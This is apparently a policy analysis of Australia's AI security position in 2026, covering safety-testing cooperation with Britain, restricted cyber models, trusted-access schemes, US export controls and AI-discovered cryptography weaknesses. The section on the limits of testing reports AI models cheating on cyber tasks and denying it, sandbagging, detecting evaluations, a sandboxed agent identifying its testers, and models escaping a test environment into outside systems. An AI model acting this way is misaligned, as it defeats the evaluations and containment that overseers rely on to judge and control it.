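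The benefit to Britain is less obvious. In the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, Charlton talks about democracies combining their expertise, and Weatherall describes Australia's AI safety researchers as extraordinarily skilled. Britain would also have a stronger position when the network's members argue over standards if another government used its methods. If the Australian institute eventually tests models against threats in the Indo-Pacific, Britain would have access to work it is less likely to do itself.

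Neither government's account of the memorandum mentions joint tests of particular models or shared access to them. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States, described in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), covers both, according to the AI Security Institute's summary. Within eight months, the two countries had jointly tested an unreleased Claude model. Australia's agreement with Canada is also more specific about administration. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* gives each side 30 days to name the officials in charge.

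### The limits of testing

A government that can test models only when developers agree to it can lose that access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had access. It was reportedly the first major model withheld from the British testers before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

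Stan reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic later that month to withhold new models from Britain until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October.

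Britain lost access in September despite its money and expertise, which weakens an argument for spending more in Australia. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent MP Kate Chaney argued in April that Britain gets early access because it funds its institute so well, and that Australia had no chance to test Mythos. Expertise probably does make developers more willing to cooperate. But if Australia had relied on British results, it would have lost them when Britain lost access.

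One response is to make testing compulsory, and the government's November proposals, reported in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, include independent evaluation. The Australian institute could also, without anyone's permission, start testing open-weight models now, or buy access to a public model and test it with its safeguards on. It would learn about the most advanced systems late, but it would build skills and a public record that a developer could not take away.

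Testers also have limited time, even in the United States, where lobbying reportedly cut a planned 90-day pre-release period, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Testers with a few weeks have to choose between many shallow tests and a few thorough ones. Automation helps with this choice, and the British institute has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is stable and uses the saved computing time where uncertainty is greater. Developers may also change a model after testers have finished, as happened with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Testers can only check such changes if they still have access after release, as Britain did with Mythos Preview.

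Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Testers will then underestimate a model's capabilities if it holds back, or overestimate its safety if it behaves better than usual. Concealing a test is difficult. In April 2026 the British institute put an agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

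Cheating can cause a different error, making a model look more capable than it is. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the institute checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Testers can catch a good deal of cheating by reading the full record of a run. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, and the institute has tried ten methods of detecting it. Some of the institute's best evidence about behaviour comes from the July accident, because the people Mythos 5 targeted were real. When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. Nobody yet knows how much of that improvement would carry over to a setting the models believed was real.

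The gap between public tests and secret threats is the one Australia's agencies are best placed to close. "The Last Ones" is a generic company network, so it cannot show whether a model would help a particular foreign service get into a particular Australian port. The AI Security Institute argues, as Merchant does, that state testers can bring in information that outsiders lack. ASD has that information for Australia and is already one of the Safety Institute's technical partners. The two could build a classified range modelled on real Australian infrastructure and use it to test any model they can lawfully obtain, without waiting for a developer to offer early access. They would probably keep the results secret, so Parliament would need private briefings to know whether the testing was being done.

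## Access to restricted cyber models for Australian defenders

When ASD first advised Australians about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Australia could not use the model. Anthropic considered it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to the public, so it gave access only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. By the end of June, Anthropic had admitted the Australian government and some Australian companies, and OpenAI had opened a similar scheme to Australia. Both companies have since widened access, but Australian organisations still struggle to fix flaws as fast as the models find them.

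### Two months outside Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could repair their own code before attackers had a comparable model. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia were among the first 50 or so participants, most of them American. According to Information Age, only the United States and United Kingdom governments had access.

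An Anthropic spokesperson told Information Age in April that the company was "coordinating closely with the US government on the timing, scope, and structure" of access abroad, and that allied democracies needed the model for defence. ASD did not directly answer when the publication asked whether it had sought access, so Australia may have asked and been told to wait, or may not have asked.

In the meantime, Anthropic briefed Australian institutions, including the Treasury and the Reserve Bank, according to Cyber Daily's *Australian organisations to gain access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reports that APRA, the banking and insurance regulator, told the firms it supervises to find and patch flaws much faster. APRA proposed no new standards. A bank could follow that advice without access to Mythos, but it could not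 use the model to search its own code.

OpenAI offered its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to countries still waiting for Mythos, and Japan accepted for its financial institutions. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5 to nine large British banks after Anthropic had turned them down, Cyber Daily reports. Competition between developers gave excluded countries another option, though both companies are subject to American law.

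### Australia's entry in June

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many maintain code that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is over three times Australia's population, so a utility or hospital serving only Australians could not reach that scale. Reaching it was not a strict condition, and the new group included power, water and health organisations, but the programme favoured suppliers with customers around the world.

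An ASD spokesperson welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and Australian companies. Anthropic confirmed that Australians would get access but did not say which ones. According to iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*, the company described the access as "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or run systems in core sectors, including national security. Anthropic allowed participants to identify themselves, so its rules do not explain why the Australian participants remained unknown. Later in June, Anthropic withdrew its strongest models worldwide for three weeks under a US order.

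OpenAI's arrangement with Australia dates from the same month. IT Brief Australia listed Australia among the governments with a partnership under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for vetting users of its cyber models. In May, the company announced Daybreak, a broader programme that builds on that scheme. *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026) explains that trusted access is mainly for finding and fixing flaws, while Daybreak also aims to help developers write secure software from the start.

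OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which accompanied its National Security Principles in July, lists Australia alongside Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and European Union institutions. It does not identify the Australian agencies taking part, the models they can use or the terms.

### How trusted access works

An ordinary model cannot distinguish a criminal's request for attack code from one made by a company testing its own network. Developers therefore train public models to refuse many such requests and add filters that block others. Under trusted access, the developer first checks who the users are and then allows them more of these requests.

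A security company applies to OpenAI's partner programme by filling in a form. If its work is a good fit, OpenAI contacts it and helps it build a product with safeguards and controls before letting it launch. Pipeline reports that the safeguards can include identity checks and a defined testing scope, which limits the systems a user may attack. From 1 June, OpenAI also required phishing-resistant sign-in for access, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak*. This makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved account and get its relaxed safeguards. Government partnerships may follow a different procedure, but OpenAI's July statement does not describe one.

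Permitted uses depend on the level of access. In May, OpenAI had three levels, according to Dataconomy. Ordinary GPT-5.5 was for general use. Vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions to review code, analyse malware, sort reported flaws and check patches. GPT-5.5-Cyber also supported red teaming and penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. By August, OpenAI was offering partners Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for the more sensitive tasks.

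The difference between levels can be very large. In a test designed by OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of complex hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary model, completed 1.5%, CyberScoop reports. The requests included bypassing logins and combining several flaws into one attack. Much of the gap is probably due to Sol's safeguards, because Sol was far more capable in a different test with them turned off. The Australian Signals Directorate described in July how Sol and an internal prototype exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave OpenAI's test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers.

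That incident also shows that vetting users does not remove the danger of a model going beyond its instructions, which can happen even when the user is honest and approved. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risks of misalignment as well as misuse.

Anthropic offers access to its models in several ways. Its Cyber Verification Program reduces safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Glasswing provides direct use of Mythos. In August, Anthropic added an indirect option, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A security product runs Mythos in the background on a fixed task and returns only the result, such as a list of patches. Customers never interact with the model directly, so they cannot ask it to write an attack.

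| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's entry | June 2026, through Project Glasswing | June 2026, through Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Defensive work with fewer safeguards | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Blue |
| Most sensitive access | Direct use of Mythos by approved organisations | Daybreak Red, including authorised attacks |
| Access through other companies | Security products that run Mythos 5 in the background | Security products and services from partners such as Cisco, Sophos, EY and PwC |
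| Financial support announced in 2026 | US$35 million in credits for securing open-source software | US$1 billion for subsidised access, training and support |

At first, Anthropic mainly restricted which organisations could use its strongest model, while OpenAI set different levels of access for different kinds of work. By August, the schemes looked more alike. In either scheme, a small Australian organisation would probably benefit most from access through other companies, because it would then need neither its own agreement with a developer nor staff who can direct a hacking model.

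Both developers have to watch for abuse. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to verify that Mythos stays within the task set by a product. When a model runs on a developer's computers, or on a cloud service it uses, the developer can also see requests and answers unless the contract and the system design prevent it. This would be sensitive for ASD because a request to examine a particular program can reveal which system the agency is worried about, and the answer may describe a way into it. Neither company has published what it can see of ASD's work.

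Anthropic's June and August announcements explain how defenders can get access, but give no notice period or right of appeal for users who lose it. The American order in June showed that a customer can lose access to a model without breaking any rules, so an organisation that relies on one of these models for its daily defence needs a replacement ready.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

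Two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, became public on 21 October 2026. They show where a powerful model speeds up defence and where it helps much less.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in discovering a PHP vulnerability, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers working with AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working exploits. An attacker could use them to take control of a server without logging in. A successful attack on a test copy also verifies the finding, since a model may report a flaw that does not exist or that nobody could use.

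People who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker privately and wait until a fix is ready to disclose it publicly. PHP's security team released emergency updates on the day of the public disclosure, so it evidently knew beforehand. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that AI also helped at this stage, by testing repairs.

Every affected server then needed the update. Publishing a patch puts defenders under time pressure, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) had warned in July that attackers might use AI to develop exploits within hours and target many victims at once. An organisation that installs updates once a month could remain exposed for weeks.

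*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency issued urgent warnings. The shutdowns were mostly a precaution and are not evidence that attackers had broken in. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, was still urging people to update their computers six days after the disclosure.

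According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is plausible but hard to prove, since an attacker who had found them earlier would have kept quiet. Trusted access was of limited use to Australian website operators that week, because they needed early warning, a patch and people to install it. Access to a model does not include private notice of flaws that others find with it.

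### Where defenders fall behind

Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. Anthropic, which supplies the tool they used, did not say in its June announcement how many had been fixed, but it did say that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

Cullen reports in *Australia now has access to Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* that Mythos had flagged 23,000 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,200 of them as high-risk. Human experts could confirm that rating for only two in every three. If that proportion held for all 6,200, about 4,100 would be high-risk and about 2,100 would not. Some of those 2,100 may be real but less dangerous, and someone has to examine them to find out.

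Spending even one working day on each high-risk report would take one person about 28 years, at 220 working days a year, before anyone wrote a patch. A large software company can divide that work among its staff, but many open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and inspect, depend on volunteers. Australian organisations use their software too, so a backlog of reports at a volunteer project overseas can delay a fix in an Australian hospital.

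Developers have begun to pay for some of this work. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's Patch the Planet project has researchers check findings and remove duplicates before sending them to maintainers. Anthropic's US$35 million in credits can help projects scan and patch code. The credits pay for model use, but maintainers still have to decide whether a suggested repair is safe.

Installing fixes causes another delay. *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that ASD alerted 340 organisations in May to flaws in cPanel, software for managing websites, and that the alert led to more than 60 confirmed incidents. If each incident involved a different organisation, more than one in six of those warned were attacked before the alert or soon after it. Finding the next flaw faster would not have helped them much.

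ASD's workload is also growing. It warned organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times in the year to June, almost 80% more than the year before. More than half of the individual warnings drew on declassified intelligence. Those warnings depended on knowing what particular attackers were doing, which an AI developer could not have learned by scanning code.

### What ASD advises and what it says about its own use

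The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has shared much more advice than detail about its own use of the models. In May, ASD (2026) said that AI could significantly improve cyber security but could not replace strong fundamentals. It warned that a badly designed AI system might give attackers new ways in, for example if it had too much access or acted on untrusted information.

Its July guidance on AI agents is more specific. Organisations should start with low-risk tasks, give an agent only the permissions it needs and require human approval for actions with serious effects. They should also log what the agent does, be able to stop it and increase its autonomy only as they gain confidence. This advice applies equally to an approved user of Mythos and a company installing an ordinary assistant, because vetting establishes who the user is but doesn't limit the damage if the model makes a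 mistake.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) told company boards to assess the risk of relying on AI providers, including the risk from foreign ownership and control. ASD faces that risk itself, because it accesses the strongest models through a link to the United States.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* says Australian organisations "must embrace AI to improve resilience". This is compatible with the earlier advice that agencies can do without the most advanced models, since an agency might use an ordinary model to sort alerts and leave Mythos to the companies that write its software. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's Rapid Review similarly found that the fundamentals remain essential but should be complemented by greater use of AI in defence.

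The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports one modest use that ASD has disclosed, which was using AI tools to help compile its annual threat report. ASD has not said publicly which restricted models it uses, which government systems it has scanned with them, how many flaws it has found or how many have been fixed. Cullen noted in June that the government had been "tight-lipped" about how it would use Mythos. By contrast, iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code* describes an American agency using the model to scan government repositories.

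Some of this secrecy is justified because a list of unpatched systems would help an attacker. But ASD could publish the number of confirmed flaws and the typical time to repair them without naming any system, which would reveal much less. ASD also collects foreign intelligence, and unpatched flaws can be valuable for that work, so Parliament has reason to ask whether ASD reports every flaw the models find to the software's makers. Outsiders can confirm that Australia obtained access, but they need this information to judge how much safer it has become.

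### The head-start argument

Anthropic argues that restricted release helps defenders by giving them a powerful model first. In June it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If a Glasswing partner fixed a flaw before then, attackers could no longer use it against updated systems. There were many flaws to fix, with more than 10,000 serious ones discovered in two months.

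Australia's head start was shorter than the original partners'. If the first unrestricted rival had appeared six months after the June announcement, the partners admitted in April would have had about eight months, and Australia about six, less the three weeks of the American freeze. In April and May, Australians benefited indirectly when American companies repaired software used in Australia, but Australians could not use Mythos on code that only Australian organisations maintain.

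Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security researcher, thought that restricting Mythos made sense but doubted that it gave defenders a real head start. He told Information Age in April that people could already get similar results by connecting public models to the right software for running them as agents. The PHP discovery gives this some support, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's ordinary model rather than its special cyber version. The evidence is not conclusive, since skilled researchers were directing Sol and may have had fewer restrictions than a normal customer. ASD updated its guidance in July to cover this kind of software, known as a "harness", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses*.

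Restriction can also fail through theft or carelessness. In April, Anthropic was investigating reports that a few unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Widening access makes such breaches harder to prevent, because each new organisation adds staff, accounts and suppliers to protect. Even perfect security would only delay the spread of these capabilities, since open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in the British cyber tests.

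Cullen's main objection is inequality between large and small organisations. Large ones can obtain tools like Mythos and hire people to act on the results. Smaller ones may get neither, and will also have to deal with many security updates for flaws that the large ones have found. A patch protects customers who install it promptly, but it can increase the risk to those who don't by showing attackers where to look. Giving every small business access to Mythos would do little to reduce that risk. Automatic updates and suppliers who maintain their systems would probably help more.

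The head start was worth having despite these objections. Attackers were going to get better tools whether or not Anthropic restricted Mythos, and limiting it mainly to defenders for a period gave software makers time to remove some serious flaws. But the head start was too short to clear the backlog. Six months after Glasswing began, researchers could still find critical flaws in one of the most widely used languages on the web.

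### Wider access from August to November

On 21 August, Anthropic made the successor model, Claude Mythos 5, available for scans in Claude Security, a product open to customers on its Enterprise plan. An Australian company with such a plan could have Mythos 5 search its code without joining Glasswing. Each finding comes with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, and a human has to approve every patch. Anthropic also promised to add Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program later.

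In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) also announced a larger partner programme to put its cyber models into existing security products and services. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed US$1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people protecting essential services in the United States and abroad. This commitment responds directly to Cullen's concern, but how much reaches Australia will depend on how OpenAI allocates it.

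On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cyber security and biology, while organisations working in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An Australian security team therefore no longer has to work for one of about 200 selected organisations to apply for direct access, though Anthropic still decides whether to accept the application.

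## American control over the models Australia depends on

In June 2026, the United States government began deciding which foreigners could use certain frontier models, and when. An executive order set up voluntary government review of new models before release. Ten days later, the government issued an export order, which it withdrew before the end of the month. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Australia has no formal say in how the United States uses its review or export powers.

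### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from his department that a company needs an export licence for dealings that would not otherwise require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it covered the Mythos and Fable models and all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

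The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

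Commerce had not used either power like this before. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, it had told industry that using software through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that authority. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also an odd basis for requiring a licence to serve an Australian hospital.

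An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. The suit may have been strong, but it could do little for Australian users in the short term, because Anthropic complied the day it received the letter and courts seldom settle a new question about export law in 18 days.

The government did have a security concern. Press reports cited by Mayer Brown say an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would let someone use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. If the officials were right, the bypass also endangered Australian networks, so Australia had some interest in seeing it closed. But the order took the models away from defenders as well as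 attackers.

Very few people had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that it had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Australia's closest contacts in Washington are in the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, none of which had a formal opportunity to point out how the order would affect allies.

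### What Australians lost

Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, from the Queensland University of Technology, explains that AI providers know where their users are but not their citizenship, and that users can disguise even their location.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An Australian engineer employed by one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the announcement did not extend access to Australian government agencies.

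Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. This uncertainty makes it hard for an ally to predict what would trigger another order or how long it would last.

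Every Australian lost Fable 5 without warning, as The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* complained. The damage was probably small, because Anthropic had launched the model only days earlier, so few organisations could have relied on it yet, and the order did not cover the company's other model families. A similar order against a model on sale for a year would be much more disruptive, because Australian universities, government agencies and health services have built American-hosted AI into their daily work.

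It is less clear whether ASD lost access. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* reports that ASD had negotiated access to Mythos to check for vulnerabilities. Australia got access through Project Glasswing, which offered an earlier version called Mythos Preview. News reports of the shutdown named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so ASD may have kept the older model. But the letter lifting the controls refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", which is broad enough to include Mythos Preview. No known public statement by ASD or Anthropic settles the question.

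### Government review before release

President Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June. Under its "voluntary framework", the US government can get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also complained that the administration was classifying the details, so most staff at the companies, who have no security clearance, could not read the rules they were supposed to follow.

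The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Australian officials may have been briefed privately. Public sources don't show whether the framework gives allies any role, or whether American testers are allowed to pass on what they find.

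Whether the framework is really voluntary is also disputed. The order's disclaimer supports the administration's view that it is, as does OpenAI's description of its own restricted release in June as a "short-term step". The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. Within days of the Fable ban, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, suggested that the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

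The critics have the stronger case, mainly because of events in June. After the letter to Anthropic, every developer knew that Commerce could cut off its foreign customers at short notice. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the federal government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and apparently without an export order. A company can still refuse to cooperate, but it has to consider the possible consequences.

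This arrangement can delay an ally's access even if nobody in Washington intends to exclude it. A developer might agree to let the Australian AI Safety Institute test a new model before release. If American officials then use the full 30 days and want to finish before anyone else starts, the Australians will get the model on the day it goes on sale. If the officials find a problem and ask for a limited release, the developer will draw up a list of approved users and share it with Washington. Australian agencies will then have to persuade the developer to include them, and the US government could still object. The White House's September request to hold new models back from British testers shows that even an ally with a far larger testing institute can face such a delay.

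American review has some value for Australia too. If it leads a developer to fix a dangerous model before release, Australian networks are safer, and Australia has paid nothing for the work. But American officials will choose what to test for and when to stop, with American interests in mind.

### The cryptography warning in December

The US government can also come between a developer and an ally when the developer has something to report. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Apple backs a fast move to post-quantum encryption* (Caruana, 2026) reports these statements alongside ASD's.

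On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found the weaknesses and that the companies had told the US government first. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) confirms that these discoveries prompted the NSA's warning. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the joint statement quoted in Information Age's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards.

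These findings are separate from a paper Anthropic published on 30 November, which described a theoretical quantum attack on the post-quantum standards. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark" and concerned other algorithms.

Whitehouse also said that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse could confirm that the discovery was new and valid, but referred people to the NSA for questions about who had made it. Britain therefore knew enough to reassure the public, but the NSA controlled what Britain could say.

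There is no known comparable account of when or how Australia was told. ASD published a post on AI and cryptography on 2 December and another on post-quantum cryptography the next day. Canberra is 16 hours ahead of Washington in December, so if ASD published the first post during its working day, it almost certainly did so before the American announcement. ASD may have had advance notice, or it may have been responding to Anthropic's paper, which was already public.

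The second post suggests slightly more strongly that ASD had been briefed. It said that frontier AI systems were already finding weaknesses in "some traditional asymmetric cryptography", the family of methods in which one key is public and the other secret, which was more specific than what the American agencies had said. But an expert could have worked this out without a briefing, because post-quantum methods replace exactly that family. ASD probably heard through the same kind of classified channel as Britain, but this is a guess based on both countries' membership of the Five Eyes.

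| Country | How its cyber agency learned | First public response | Main deadline for moving to post-quantum methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directly from the developers | 2 December | NSA advises national security systems to accelerate immediately |
| Britain | From its American partner, through classified channels | 3 December | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 |
| Australia | No public account found | 2 or 3 December | Stop using traditional asymmetric methods by the end of 2030 |
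| Canada | No public account found | 5 December | High-priority systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 |

The Canadian entries come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), which does not mention an American briefing either.

Some American companies knew early. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet firm Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" urgent that he could not yet describe. In April, Anthropic had said it would share its findings on emerging model capabilities with Australia. Few such findings could be more important than a model's ability to find weaknesses in the world's cryptography. Anthropic may have told Australia privately, but if Australia heard only from the NSA, the promise added nothing in this case.

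There are good reasons to tell the US government first. The NSA has the specialists to check such a claim, and each additional person who knows the method increases the risk of a leak. These reasons justify waiting days or perhaps weeks before telling allies. They are weaker reasons for letting the NSA decide which allies learn the details, because the NSA also breaks codes and might want to use a weakness before others repair it.

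A few days' delay in hearing the news would have done Australia little harm, since replacing cryptography takes years. The details matter more, because adversaries already record encrypted messages hoping to read them later, and ASD needs to know which algorithms are weak to decide which systems to fix first. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the details, plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027. ASD's deadline for Australian organisations is at least three and a half years later. Part of the difference is that the companies have skilled engineers and relatively few old systems. Britain also kept its 2030 deadline after its briefing, so what it learned was evidently not alarming enough to change the date.

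### What an ally can do

The United States Studies Centre proposes managed dependence, in which Australia would accept that it needs American models and use what it can offer to get firmer terms. Merchant recommends a Technology Prosperity Deal with Washington, access terms with the developers, and an exchange in which Australia hosts data centres in return for guaranteed use of models. The Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* similarly argues that the immediate priority is to influence how the United States shares models with allies.

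Only a commitment from the US government could have helped Australia during the June order, such as a standing exemption for the security agencies of close allies, so this would be the most valuable of these terms. An access agreement with Anthropic would have been useless for those 18 days, because Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department. Running the model in an Australian data centre would not have avoided the licence requirement either, since it applied to all exports and all foreign users. Commerce wrote an exemption for selected organisations within two weeks, and could plausibly write one for ASD in advance.

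Critics at The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, think the June shutdown discredits the whole approach. The site's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* argues that "agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty", and that Australia should not rely on negotiated access for its most critical functions. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* argues that a country cut off in this way has no recourse, because no authority stands above the two governments.

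They are right that a future administration could break any agreement, but an Australian model would solve only part of the problem. A model some way behind the frontier could keep routine services running during a shutdown, but it could not replace Mythos for finding software flaws. Nor would ASD have learned by owning one that a laboratory in California had found weaknesses in cryptography. Australia would still need good relations with the people who know about such findings.

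Managed dependence looks better in the cryptography case, because Britain got its information through an intelligence relationship that Australia shares, without any AI agreement. Australia could still ask for a right Britain apparently lacked, to hear from the developer at the same time as the NSA, under whatever secrecy the NSA requires. Developers would probably want Washington's permission first, particularly after June, so this right too would have to go into an agreement between governments.

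Vikas Kumar argues in the Lowy Institute's *Australia's AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race* that Australia should be ready to adapt quickly, because it cannot know whether the next bottleneck will be computing power, electricity, skills or access to models. Kumar would therefore judge a policy by whether it leaves the country better able to respond to the next change, for instance by improving the government's technical expertise or making new systems easier to evaluate. Kumar was responding to a voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House, but the argument also applies to a sudden loss of access to models.

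An agency that had tested several models and could switch between them in a day would have lost little on 12 June. ASD wants similar flexibility in cryptography, with manufacturers building products whose algorithms customers can easily replace. An organisation with such products can act on a warning without being told exactly what is wrong. The main attraction of these preparations is that Australia can make them without American permission.

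Switching between American suppliers protects Australia only if Washington restricts one of them at a time. By 26 June, Washington had restricted Anthropic's newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit its own. An Australian team that wanted an equally good substitute would have had to settle for an older or open-weight model. That would be tolerable for most government work, but using a model several months behind could matter a good deal to a team trying to find a flaw before an attacker does.

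The G7 discussed a more collective approach at its summit in Evian, France, five days after the export order. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, G7 leaders worked on a "trusted partners" scheme. Commerce used the same phrase in its letter of 26 June, but to refer to particular organisations, and nothing public connects the two.

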